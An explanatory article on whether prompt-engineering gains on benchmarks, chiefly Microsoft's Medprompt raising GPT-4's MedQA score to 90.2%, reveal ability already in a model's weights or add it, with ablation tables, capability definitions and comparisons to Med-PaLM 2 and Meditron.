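# Do Large Benchmark Gains from Prompt Engineering Reveal Capability a Model Already Had?

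## The inference from a better prompt to a hidden ability

In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, on a set of US medical exam questions. The model answered 81.4% correctly with a plain prompt and 90.2% with an engineered prompt and no retraining.

The set holds 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination, so the difference is about 112 questions. Either GPT-4 could already answer those questions and the plain prompt didn't elicit the answers, or the new prompt and the procedure around it supplied part of what GPT-4 needed to answer them. Researchers disagree about which description fits gains like this one.

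### Weights, prompts and scores

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that could come next. A separate routine uses those scores to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The model computes the scores using its weights, which are numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while people use the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, usually on data from one field or task. Med-PaLM 2, for example, is a specialist model that Google fine-tuned for medicine.

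The prompt is the text that the model receives before it starts to answer. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question and some instructions, while a few-shot prompt also includes solved questions as examples before the one to be answered. The plain prompt in the medical case was few-shot, with the same five solved questions every time. A prompt can also get the model to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The routine that picks tokens usually has some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A majority vote runs the question several times and takes the most frequent answer.

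A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score on it is the share it gets right. The prompt gain is then a simple subtraction, with the weights held constant:

prompt gain = score(weights, engineered prompt) − score(weights, baseline prompt)

Prompt engineering raised GPT-4's score on the medical questions by 8.8 points. That gain is large but not unprecedented. Nori and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, changed by more than 10% without any change to the model's weights.

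### The argument in premises

The step from a prompt gain to a hidden ability goes roughly like this:

1. The same weights produced both scores.
2. The score with the engineered prompt was higher.
3. The prompt, and the procedure around it, supplied nothing that counts as skill at the task.
4. So the skill behind the extra correct answers was in the weights already.

The revealed reading of the gain is that the conclusion is true. The added reading is that the prompt, its examples or the surrounding procedure supplied part of the ability, which means denying premise 3.

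The first two premises are less doubtful. Premise 1 holds by design, unless the company hosting the model replaced it between runs. Premise 2 can fail if someone adjusted the prompt until it happened to suit one set of questions. The usual safeguard is to test the prompt on a held-out set, meaning questions that nobody used while designing it.

Premise 3 is clearly false of some prompts. Nori and colleagues mention the extreme case of a prompt that contains a lookup table of the benchmark's questions. It would do very well on those questions, and nobody would credit the weights for that. Other prompts are so bare that it is hard to see what skill they could contain. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on French-to-English translation, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. On the larger of two versions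 of the model, OpenAI's original zero-shot format scored 18.7, and ten solved examples in the same style raised the score to 27.9. A prompt with no examples, just the names of the two languages with a colon after each, scored 33.3.

Ten sentence pairs are too few to teach a model French. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that the examples had mostly helped the model locate a task it had already learned, and that a colon could do this just as well. The inference is good for translation, though the evidence is thin, covering only one task and two models. On the smaller model, the colon prompt scored slightly lower than the ten examples (23.5 against 25.1). For the larger model, OpenAI had originally reported 38.3 with 64 examples, a test that Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun. Most engineered prompts fall somewhere between the colon and the lookup table, and placing them requires asking what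 the gain consists of.

### Four sources of a prompt gain

A model may be able to answer a benchmark question and still be marked wrong. It may write "the second option" when the grading script looks for a letter, or it may misinterpret an instruction. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) gives unstable generation, ambiguous wording and answer parsing as reasons not to treat a single failed item as a missing capability. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe an example from Hu and Frank. Researchers can show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask it to reply 1 or 2 for the better sentence, or they can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The second method often gives better results, which suggests that the models can distinguish grammatical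 from ungrammatical sentences but have trouble with the question format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about a test of whether a model can follow another person's false belief.

A prompt that removes such an obstacle is the clearest case for the revealed reading, and a defender of the added reading can readily accept it. There is also evidence from inside a network that a skill can be present while the score stays low. Millière and Rathkopf cite a small model trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) that had formed a general method while memorised answers still interfered with it. However, it took further training rather than a prompt to remove those answers.

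People disagree about what is an obstacle and what is part of the skill. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat average humans at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, saw the scores fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. If counting is part of analogical reasoning, a prompt or tool that handles it does some of the reasoning for the model; otherwise, it only removes an obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf lean towards the view that counting is separate.

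Chain of thought changes how much computation happens before the model gives an answer. Theoretical results show that transformers, the standard model design, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. Each token of written reasoning adds another pass, and the model can read its own intermediate results back in. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a student who fails a sum in her head but gets it at once with pen and paper, and they count the success as latent competence. Their best example involves no written reasoning. An experimental model by Geiping and colleagues can repeat an internal step as many times as its operator chooses before it answers. The task was to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more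 it favoured "glow sticks". The prompt was identical throughout, so it cannot have supplied any new information.

Someone who thinks the prompt added the ability can accept all of this. Pen and paper do extend what a student can do, and it is reasonable to call mental arithmetic and arithmetic on paper two abilities. The two sides agree on the facts and disagree about whether "able" means able with the paper or without it.

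Then there is information about the task. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) measures it as the mutual information between the task Θ and the prompt C, which one can write as

I(Θ; C) = H(Θ) − H(Θ | C)

where H stands for uncertainty in bits. In words, it is how much less uncertain the task is once the prompt is known. If eight tasks are equally likely and the prompt settles which one is meant, it carries 3 bits. What the formula leaves open is what those bits are about. Three bits can pick out French from eight languages that the model already translates. Three bits can also state which of eight billing codes a particular hospital uses for a sprained wrist, and then they are a piece of the answer. The revealed reading fits the first kind of prompt and the added reading fits the second, though the count is the same.

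Real prompts can both draw out an ability the model already had and teach it something new. Millière and Rathkopf describe a comparison in which people had beaten language models at sentences with deeply nested clauses, after receiving instructions, training and feedback that the models did not get. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. The examples seem to make the test fair, and Millière and Rathkopf treat them that way, but the people may have learned something from their training, just as the models may have learned from the examples.

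Averaging over several runs tells the model nothing and can still raise the score. Suppose that only two answers compete on a question, and that the model gives the right one on 60% of independent runs. The chance that at least three runs out of five are right is

0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² ≈ 0.68

At 40% per run, the same vote is right only 32% of the time. Voting amplifies the model's tendency towards an answer, even a wrong one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts questions by the model's probability of solving them: practically zero, reliably high, and an unstable region in between. A vote can lift a question out of the unstable region, but it does nothing for one whose probability is practically zero. On the revealed reading, this settles the matter, since the right answer was already the most likely one. A decent reply in defence of the added reading is that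 reliability is a large part of what people want from an ability. If a doctor reached the right diagnosis on only three days out of five, taking a vote among five of her independent diagnoses would make her more reliable.

### Where the two readings part

The disagreement is partly about words, but the two readings also predict different results from ablations, in which researchers remove one component of a method and measure how far the score drops. If researchers remove the facts, rules and worked solutions but keep the format and the room for reasoning, most of the gain should remain on the revealed reading and disappear on the added reading. Removing the chain of thought doesn't distinguish between them, because both predict a drop.

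The wording of successful prompts is also evidence. A prompt that only draws out an existing ability can be short and general, and should work about as well in law as in medicine, whereas one that supplies the skill should contain many things that a capable newcomer would need to be told. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) concerns training rather than prompting, but it suggests why the amount of information matters, since a latent capability may surface with very little data while teaching a new one requires more information. It also points out that a latent ability and an absent one can start from the same zero-shot score, so a poor result with the baseline prompt is compatible with either.

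The two readings should disagree most when the weights lack a necessary fact, such as the dose of a drug approved after training ended. Rewording a prompt cannot reveal a dose that the weights do not contain, so on the revealed reading the gain on such questions should be close to zero. A prompt that states the dose should produce a large gain, and this kind of case best supports the added reading.

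*Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024) proposes checking whether the improvement from chain-of-thought examples on familiar questions carries over to problems that combine the same concepts in new ways. Only then have the examples elicited reasoning. This check is useful for catching a prompt that works like a lookup table. It is less useful for deciding whether a general skill came from the model or the prompt, because a rule written in the prompt will also carry over to new problems it covers.

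### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a model correctly answers 60 of 100 exam questions on hospital record-keeping with the baseline prompt. With an engineered prompt, it gets the same 60 right and 20 more. An investigator examines each of the 20 new answers. For some, the model had chosen the right option before, but in a format the grading script could not read. Others needed several steps of arithmetic, which the model got right once it wrote them out. Some depended on the hospital's own coding rule, which the new prompt states. For the rest, the model had usually been right but was wrong on the graded run, and a vote over five runs corrected the error.

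Here are two ways in which the 20 could divide:

| Source of the new answers | Division A | Division B |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle removed | 8 | 2 |
| More computation | 5 | 3 |
| Task information | 4 | 13 |
| Averaging over runs | 3 | 2 |
| Total gain | 20 | 20 |
| Already in the weights, if everything except task information counts | 16 | 7 |
| Already in the weights, if only removed obstacles count | 8 | 2 |

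The score rises from 60 to 80 in both columns. A generous judge attributes 16 of the 20 added points to ability the model already had under Division A, and 7 under Division B. A strict judge, who counts scratch paper and repeated runs as outside help, attributes 8 and 2. Someone who sees only the two scores cannot tell these cases apart.

Real gains don't divide so cleanly among a prompt's components. Suppose that 5 of the questions need both the coding rule and the written steps. Removing either one loses all 5, so the separate losses add up to more than the whole gain. If the investigator instead adds the components one by one, whichever of the two is added last gets credit for all 5. Nori and colleagues warn of this problem in their own component counts. They consider the Shapley value, a game-theory method that averages a component's contribution over every possible order, to be sounder,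 but they don't calculate it because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of components.

### "Unlock" and "learn"

Researchers' choice of verb often implies whether the model already had the ability. Nori and colleagues, who changed no weights, write that better prompting can "unlock deeper specialist capabilities". Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), who also left the weights unchanged, present a prompt optimizer in *GEPA*, a program that proposes prompts, scores them on labelled examples and keeps the best. They describe it as designed to "learn high-level rules from trial and error".

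The papers also classify the prompt differently. Nori and colleagues treat the choice of prompting strategy as a hyperparameter of the testing process, which makes it part of the instrument that measures the model. Agrawal and colleagues list prompts alongside weights as learnable parameters of the system, and their method adjusts the prompts while keeping the weights fixed. A higher score from a better prompt is a better measurement of the same system under the first classification, but the result of changing the system under the second. Nori and colleagues are not entirely consistent, though. They also say that examples in a prompt can have effects similar to fine-tuning, and few people would say that fine-tuning on medical data only unlocks ability a model already had.

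Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, go further toward the view that prompts reveal existing ability, and say that nearly every major capability of language models was "first unlocked through prompting". They also distinguish prompt science, which varies prompts to test claims about how models behave, from prompt engineering, which looks for the best prompt for one model, task and dataset without trying to explain why it works. By that standard, a benchmark gain from prompt engineering does not support the word "unlocked" without further experiments to test why the prompt worked.

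### What it is for a model to have a capability

Premise 3 is about what "counts as" skill, so it depends on some account of capability. Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer one in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They identify a model with its weights and its architecture, which is the structure of the computation that uses those weights. They treat prompts and the routine that picks tokens as background conditions. They compare the model to a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He will make mistakes in a badly lit room, but he is no less of an expert because of them.

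According to Harding and Sharadin, most people in machine learning take a model to be able to do something if there are some background conditions in which it reliably does it. They find this too permissive, because a model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without doing any addition. On their definition, a model is able to do X if and only if there are background conditions in which the following holds reliably across questions: if the output is best explained by its being directed at doing X, then the model succeeds at X. As shorthand for the "if" part, they say that the model "tries", without committing to its having intentions. They also give a behavioural test for trying. The output should change when something that matters to the sum changes, such as 23 becoming 24, but not when only the phrasing changes. The evaluator discards outputs that fail the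 test and counts successes among the rest.

The words "there are" matter most for prompt gains, because they mean that one good prompt is enough to establish the ability and that failure with the baseline prompt is little evidence against it. On this account, few-shot examples help get the model to try the right task, and chain of thought raises its chance of success when it tries. Harding and Sharadin also hold that changes to the sampling procedure alter performance without changing the capability, which would seem to include majority voting. The account therefore treats gains from removing obstacles, adding computation and averaging as revealing an ability the model already had.

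The analysis works less well for prompts that supply task information. A prompt that gives the answer correctly fails the test. But a prompt that states the hospital's coding rule passes, because the model's outputs follow the facts of each record and ignore the phrasing. Taken literally, the analysis then implies that the model could code that hospital's records all along, although its weights don't contain the rule. It is more accurate to say that the model could already apply such a rule when someone stated it. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which deals with models that handle images as well as text, separates these two abilities. It reports one score for a task when the model gets no help with the prerequisites (natural capability) and another when the experimenter supplies them correctly (intrinsic capability). A coding exam could also report separate scores with and without the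 rule.

Harding and Sharadin think it appropriate to speak of a new model when the procedure around a model becomes especially complex, with many calls chained together, and they say that where to draw the boundary is largely a matter of convention. Someone who draws it at a lower level of complexity can therefore accept their whole analysis and still hold that the 90.2% belongs to a larger system that includes GPT-4.

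*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability by average performance rather than by whether there are some conditions under which the model succeeds. A capability is present when average performance, over a range of questions and prompts, stays above a threshold and is robust to small changes of wording. Suppose the record-keeping model averages 63 over twenty ordinary phrasings and reaches 80 only with the engineered one, and the threshold is 75. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, the model has the ability as long as the 80 comes from real attempts. Under the averaging definition the ability is not present, though *The Master Key Hypothesis* would still call it latent if prompting can elicit it, and absent only if the model would need training to acquire it. The averaging definition is easier to test because an evaluator can sample some prompts and stop. If the definition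 requires only that "there are some conditions", one success shows that the ability is present, but even after a hundred failed prompts the next one might work.

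## Medprompt: a general model overtakes medically tuned models

GPT-4 scored 90.2% on the 1,273 medical exam questions in the MedQA benchmark using Medprompt, a prompting method that a Microsoft team published in November 2023. The previous record was 86.5%, held by Google's specialist model Med-PaLM 2. Until then, researchers had mostly improved language models' performance in medicine by training them on medical material, but Medprompt used a general-purpose model without adapting its weights to medicine.

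The result did a lot to popularise the view that prompting reveals capability a model already had, and Microsoft described it that way from the start. Its blog post *The Power of Prompting*, published the same day as the paper, describes prompting as "evoking this kind of domain-specific expertise" from general models. The press reported the result similarly. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Medprompt demonstrates the power of prompting* credited the new prompting strategy with taking GPT-4 past the specialised models.

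### GPT-4 with plain prompts

Several of the same researchers had tested GPT-4 that March, when OpenAI released it. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) deliberately used the simplest prompts they could. Each prompt began with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge, then gave the question and its options, and ended where the letter of the answer belonged. The researchers also raised the scores of the tokens for the valid letters so that the model would choose one of them. The model had to answer in a single token, so it could not write out its reasoning first.

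GPT-4 scored 78.9% zero-shot and 81.4% with five solved examples. The researchers drew those five at random for each question, although the November paper describes them as fixed.

They also had access to GPT-4-base, the model as it was before OpenAI trained it further to follow instructions and behave safely. With the same plain prompt and five examples, GPT-4-base scored 86.1%. A general model had come within 0.4 points, or about five questions, of Med-PaLM 2's best score. The two versions of GPT-4 have different weights, so the difference between their scores isn't a prompt gain. But it does suggest that the first phase of training had given GPT-4 more medical ability than the released model displayed with a plain prompt, which is roughly what one would expect on the revealed reading.

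### How Medprompt works

Medprompt has a preparation stage that runs once and an answering stage that runs for every test question. The preparation stage needs a training set of questions from the same kind of exam, with their correct answers (the labels). MedQA comes with a training set, and Google had used 10,178 questions from that set to fine-tune Med-PaLM 2.

1. A small separate model from OpenAI converts each training question into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for questions with similar meanings.
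2. GPT-4 writes a chain of thought for each training question and finishes with an answer.
3. The program compares this answer with the label. If they differ, it discards the question. If they agree, it stores the question with its embedding, reasoning and answer.
4. When a test question arrives, the program computes its embedding and retrieves the five stored questions nearest to it.
5. It puts these five, with their reasoning, in front of the test question. GPT-4 then reasons and answers five times, and the program shuffles the answer choices before each run.
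6. The most frequent of the five answers becomes the final answer.

"Nearest" has an exact meaning here. If v and w are the embeddings of two questions, the distance between them is

distance(v, w) = 1 − (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as arrows. Two arrows that point the same way have distance 0, and two at right angles have distance 1.

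The filter in the third step removes explanations that lead to a wrong answer, because GPT-4 sometimes invents facts when it explains things. The check is crude, since a bad explanation can still end in the right letter. The paper sometimes describes giving GPT-4 each training question with the correct answer, but the algorithm and the published template leave the answer out. The filter only makes sense if GPT-4 doesn't see the answer first.

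Shuffling the answer options reduces the effect of position bias. When a model has no clear answer, it may tend to pick the first option, for example, whatever it contains. If the order stayed the same, this bias would push all five runs towards the same wrong answer, and the vote would confirm it. With shuffling, the bias favours a different answer each time and tends to cancel out. Shuffling also makes the five chains of thought more varied, which improves the vote.

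One published example concerns a marathon runner with pain on the right side and ribs 4 and 5 that don't move properly when he breathes out. The task is to choose the muscle that would help correct this. For Med-PaLM 2, clinicians wrote a brief explanation that the pectoralis minor is the only option that starts from the third to fifth ribs. GPT-4's longer explanation begins with the muscles between the ribs, sets them aside because they are not among the options, and then works out how the pectoralis minor could pull the ribs down when the shoulder blade is fixed.

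None of the six steps is specific to medicine, so someone could swap in a training set of law questions and run the same program. Nori and colleagues found the combination by trying strategies by hand, a search that prompt optimizers now automate.

### Scores on nine question sets

The team tested Medprompt on nine sets of medical questions. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams. In PubMedQA, the model reads a paper's abstract and answers a research question with yes, no or maybe. The last six sets in the table belong to MMLU, a general benchmark that covers 57 subjects.

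| Question set | Questions | Med-PaLM 2, best score | GPT-4, five examples | GPT-4, Medprompt | Gain over five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 86.5 | 81.4 | 90.2 | 8.8 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 81.8 | 75.2 | 82.0 | 6.8 |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 79.1 | 6.7 |
| Clinical knowledge | 265 | 88.7 | 86.4 | 95.8 | 9.4 |
| Medical genetics | 100 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 98.0 | 6.0 |
| Anatomy | 135 | 84.4 | 80.0 | 89.6 | 9.6 |
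| Professional medicine | 272 | 95.2 | 93.8 | 95.2 | 1.4 |
| College biology | 144 | 95.8 | 95.1 | 97.9 | 2.8 |
| College medicine | 173 | 83.2 | 76.9 | 89.0 | 12.1 |

Medprompt beat Med-PaLM 2 on eight datasets and tied with it on professional medicine. Some of the leads are tiny, such as one question out of 500 on PubMedQA. On the other hand, Med-PaLM 2's score on each dataset is the best from several prompting methods, while Medprompt used one method throughout.

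Microsoft's headline figure for MedQA was a 27% reduction in error. Med-PaLM 2 got 13.5% of the questions wrong and Medprompt got 9.8% wrong, so the reduction is

(13.5 − 9.8) / 13.5 ≈ 27%

That is 3.7 points in absolute terms, or about 47 questions. Measured against GPT-4's own score with five examples, the error rate falls from 18.6% to 9.8%, so taken at face value, prompting removed 47% of GPT-4's mistakes.

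### What the ablation adds up to

Nori and colleagues added the components one at a time and measured the score after each. In the text of the paper, they credit chain of thought with 3.4 points, few-shot examples with 2.2 and the shuffled vote with 2.2. These add up to 7.8, which is a point short of the 8.8 in the table above. The chart that Microsoft published alongside the paper gives the whole sequence, and the main source of each gain can be set beside it:

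| Prompt on MedQA | Score | Added by this step | In questions | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 81.7 | | | |
| Five random examples | 83.9 | 2.2 | 28 | Obstacle removed, some task information |
| The same, with reasoning by GPT-4 | 87.3 | 3.4 | 43 | More computation |
| Nearest examples instead of random ones | 88.4 | 1.1 | 14 | Task information |
| Five shuffled runs and a vote | 90.2 | 1.8 | 23 | Averaging over runs |

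The total gain is 8.5 points, from a zero-shot score of 81.7%. The paper's text omits the 1.1 points for choosing the nearest examples and gives the vote 2.2 points, while the chart gives it 1.8. The larger figure probably comes from a bigger version of Medprompt, with twenty examples and eleven runs. That version scored 90.6%, which is 2.2 points above the 88.4% reached before the vote.

A more serious problem is that the plain prompts in the chart score higher than they did in March. The zero-shot score rose from 78.9% to 81.7%, and the score with five random examples rose from 81.4% to 83.9%. Luckier examples can't explain both increases, since the zero-shot prompt has none.

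The most likely explanation is that the model had changed. This explanation comes from *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up mostly about OpenAI's newer o1-preview, which scored 96.0% on MedQA zero-shot. The paper mentions that the original Medprompt used GPT-4 Turbo, a version from November 2023, and a note to its results attributes the 81.4% to the first release of GPT-4. A chart in Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models* also shows GPT-4 Turbo at each stage from the zero-shot prompt to full Medprompt.

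So the famous comparison of 81.4% with 90.2% doesn't hold the weights constant, and the first premise of the argument for a hidden ability fails for it. We can repair the argument with the chart's own baseline of five random examples, which scores 83.9%. Full Medprompt raises the score to 90.2%. This prompt gain of 6.3 points is about 80 questions instead of 112, and it cuts errors by 39% instead of 47%. The gain is still large, but more than a quarter of the original 8.8 points seems to have come from OpenAI's new model rather than Medprompt.

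The gain from each step is less certain than the total gain because it depends on the order in which the techniques were added. Nori and colleagues chose that order, roughly from simple to complicated. Voting can help only when runs disagree, and runs disagree more when each contains a chain of thought. If voting had been added before chain of thought, it might have contributed less than 1.8 points, and chain of thought more than 3.4.

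### Do the retrieved questions contain the answers?

Switching from random examples to the nearest ones matters more to the argument than the size of the gain suggests. Medprompt searches a large collection of solved exam questions for those most like the one it has to answer. If the collection contains near copies of test questions, Medprompt works partly by looking up answers, which strongly supports the view that the prompt adds capability rather than revealing it.

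A question from the March study shows how this could happen. A 72-year-old smoker becomes short of breath within three days of starting glaucoma eyedrops, and the model has to pick the drug responsible. The answer is timolol, which can narrow the airways. Five random exam questions are unlikely to mention timolol, but the five most similar ones might well include another patient with the same reaction, in which case the model would only have to copy the answer.

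If this happened often, switching from random to nearest examples should have raised the score a lot, but it added 1.1 points, or 14 questions. Even those 14 may not be due to copying, since a similar question can also show the model what kind of reasoning to use. Chance alone also moves a score on 1,273 questions by about 0.9 points (one standard error), although comparing two prompts on the same questions is somewhat more precise.

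The 1.1 points aren't a strict upper limit on what the training questions contributed, because a random example sometimes contains a useful fact too. But other evidence also suggests that the choice of examples hardly mattered. In March, Nori and colleagues had compared random examples with ones that a panel of clinicians had picked for Google. The clinicians' examples did slightly better on MedQA (82.3% against 81.4%) and slightly worse on a version with five options per question (78.2% against 78.6%). The differences would probably be larger if GPT-4 were getting its medical knowledge from the examples.

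### Reasoning by clinicians and by GPT-4

Another comparison seems at first to strongly favour the revealed reading. Nori and colleagues gave GPT-4 five fixed examples with reasoning that clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2, and it scored 83.8%. It scored 86.9% with reasoning it had written itself. Neither test used a vote.

GPT-4 scored 83.8% with the experts' explanations, almost the same as the 83.9% it scored with five random examples and no reasoning. If the two runs are comparable, the experts' explanations did not improve the score, while GPT-4's own raised it by about three points. The simplest version of the added reading is that a prompt passes human expertise to the model, in which case the experts' explanations should have helped most.

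Nori and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's explanations may have worked better because they suit the model's own strengths and weaknesses, or because the clinicians' versions carried assumptions that don't fit every question. They also note that GPT-4's explanations were longer and went in smaller steps. Models tend to imitate the examples in their prompts, so the longer explanations probably made GPT-4 reason at greater length. If so, some of the three-point gain came from extra computation.

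Extra computation alone isn't enough, though. In March, Nori and colleagues had told GPT-4 to "think step by step" about questions from an official sample exam before giving a final answer, and the score didn't improve. That test used an earlier version of the model and a different exam, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the 3.4 points for chain of thought depended on showing GPT-4 what good reasoning looks like for this kind of question. Someone who thinks prompting adds capability could reasonably say that this taught the model something.

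But GPT-4 wrote the reasoning in the examples that were supposed to teach it, so every medical statement in that reasoning came from its own weights. Only the exam questions, their answer options and their labels came from outside. A label that picks one of four options carries at most 2 bits, so the five labels in a prompt carry at most 10 bits, all about questions other than the one GPT-4 is being asked.

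This reply seems mostly right, but the labels in the prompt were also used to choose which of GPT-4's explanations to keep. GPT-4 cannot perfectly tell its good explanations from its bad ones, or it would make fewer mistakes, so the answer key did part of that filtering. Experts wrote the key, although they wrote none of the reasoning. The ablation doesn't test Medprompt without the filter, so we can't tell how many points the filter contributed.

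The amount of the 8.5-point gain that counts as outside help depends on what one includes. It is 1.1 points if only the switch to the nearest examples counts, 3.3 if the random examples count too, and 6.7 if the filtered reasoning also counts as teaching, leaving only the vote's contribution outside the count. The low figure fits the evidence on copied answers better, but the ablation doesn't exclude the others.

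### Held-out questions and other subjects

Nori and colleagues held out a random 20% of every question set and didn't look at it until the design was final. Averaged over the nine sets, Medprompt scored 90.6% on the questions they had worked with and 91.3% on the held-out ones.

This is good evidence that they hadn't fitted the method to particular questions. The held-out score was also higher on six of the nine sets, but that adds little, since coin flips would give six or more about a quarter of the time, and the held-out part of the genetics set has only 20 questions. The check doesn't address the issue of retrieved answers, because Medprompt searched the training set when answering the held-out questions, just as it did for the rest.

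The team then ran Medprompt on eight exams outside the original nine: electrical engineering, machine learning, philosophy, accounting, law, psychology and two sets of nursing questions. The average gain over a zero-shot prompt was 7.3 points, and they give 7.1 points as the corresponding gain on the medical sets. (The 7.1 matches the average of the last column in the table of scores, which starts from five examples. From the zero-shot scores of March, the average would be 7.9.)

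Medprompt's gains were similar in size across different subjects, as we would expect if prompting reveals capability the model already had. This shows that a prompt designer doesn't need medical knowledge to get the gain. It doesn't rule out that the method supplies some of the capability, since Medprompt takes its examples from whatever subject it is working on.

The gain was smaller on MMLU as a whole. In Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier*, GPT-4 goes from 86.4% with five examples to 89.1% with Medprompt, and to 89.56% with twenty runs per question instead of five. To reach 90.10%, the team had to build a fairly complicated system around the model, adding a set of simpler prompts and a rule that chose between the two kinds of answer based on GPT-4's confidence in each.

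### Memorised questions

MedQA is public, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's training data. If that data included the test questions, a better prompt might help GPT-4 recall an answer it had partly memorised. The prompt would then reveal something the model already had, but it would be memory of the exam rather than medical skill.

In March, Nori and colleagues built a test for this. They gave GPT-4 the first half of a question and had it continue. A continuation counted as a near match if it was at least 95% similar, character by character, to the real second half. GPT-4 produced near matches for 17% of the items on SQuAD 2.0, a well-known reading test. On two official sets of practice material for the US medical licensing exam, it never reached 50% similarity.

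A match is strong evidence of memorisation, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it, because a model can remember an answer without being able to recite the question. The March paper also reports the lack of matches only for the official practice material, not for MedQA. GPT-4's score on the larger of the two official sets, 2,173 questions that the researchers had to buy, is more reassuring. With five examples, it answered 86.7% correctly, better than its score on the public MedQA. GPT-4's medical ability clearly doesn't depend on having seen MedQA. This supports the baseline score but not the gain from Medprompt, because the team didn't try Medprompt on the purchased questions in the November study.

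### Why the comparison with Med-PaLM 2 is not a clean test

Med-PaLM 2 is a fine-tuned version of Google's PaLM 2, while Medprompt was used with GPT-4, a different model with different training data. Many readers took the result to mean that prompting beats fine-tuning, but a test of that would have to apply both methods to the same model.

Med-PaLM 2 also relied on elaborate prompting. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called ensemble refinement. The model first writes 11 chains of thought, each with an answer. It then reads all 11 and writes an improved explanation and answer, and it does this 33 times. A majority vote among the 33 answers determines the final one. This takes 44 model calls per question, compared with five for Medprompt.

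With the prompting methods lined up, the MedQA scores look like this:

| Model | Five examples, no reasoning | Elaborate prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2 | 79.7 | 85.4 (44 calls) |
| GPT-4, first release | 81.4 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.9 | 90.2 (5 calls) |

Google's 86.5% is missing because it came from another version of Med-PaLM 2, which the team had fine-tuned on MedQA alone.

GPT-4 was ahead of Med-PaLM 2, the specialist model, when both had plain prompts. Its first release led by 1.7 points, eight months before Medprompt. GPT-4 seemed to need Medprompt to overtake because people compared its score from a plain prompt with Med-PaLM 2's score from an elaborate one. With Medprompt, GPT-4 Turbo's lead grew only from 4.2 points to 4.8.

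Med-PaLM 2 also gained 5.7 points from prompting with its weights fixed, close to GPT-4 Turbo's 6.3. Google had already trained it on thousands of MedQA questions, so a few examples in the prompt could hardly have taught it much about the exam. Reasoning at length and combining many runs still helped, which makes it more plausible that computation and averaging produced most of GPT-4's gain as well. But this method, ensemble refinement, lowered Med-PaLM 2's score on PubMedQA from 79.2% to 75.0% and on professional medicine from 95.2% to 92.3%.

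Google and Microsoft both used solved exam questions, so this was not a comparison between a model with medical training data and one without. Google used the questions to fine-tune its model, while Microsoft kept them in a collection and put five at a time into the prompt. Separating the effect of prompting from that of fine-tuning would require testing a single base model with and without medical fine-tuning, using both the plain and the elaborate prompt each time.

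## Medical retests with matched models, altered questions and newer models

Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, allows a nearly fair comparison of prompting and fine-tuning. Because its weights are public, one team could train it further into a medical model, Meditron 70B, while another tried to get the best results it could from the original by prompting.

The prompting team was Maharjan, Garikipati and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMedLM*. They followed Medprompt closely, with retrieved examples, written reasoning and a vote over shuffled answer options, and compared their scores with the ones that Meditron's developers had published. On MedQA, the four scores are:

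| Model | Plain zero-shot prompt | Elaborate prompting | Prompt gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 46.4 | 67.2 | 20.8 |
| Meditron 70B | 65.4 | 70.2 | 4.8 |
| Gain from fine-tuning | 19.0 | 3.0 | |

Prompting and fine-tuning each raised Llama 2's score by about 20 points. If the two gains didn't overlap, they should roughly add up, and Meditron, the fine-tuned model, would score about 86% with elaborate prompting. It scored 70.2%, so around 16 points of improvement seem to be achievable with either method.

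Some of that overlap probably comes just from answering in the right form. This version of Llama 2 had no training in following instructions, and *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a model may not reliably give a usable answer to a zero-shot prompt. Another part may come from practice with the exam. *MEDITRON-70B* (2023) describes fine-tuning on MedQA's training questions, and Maharjan's team put the most similar training questions into the prompt.

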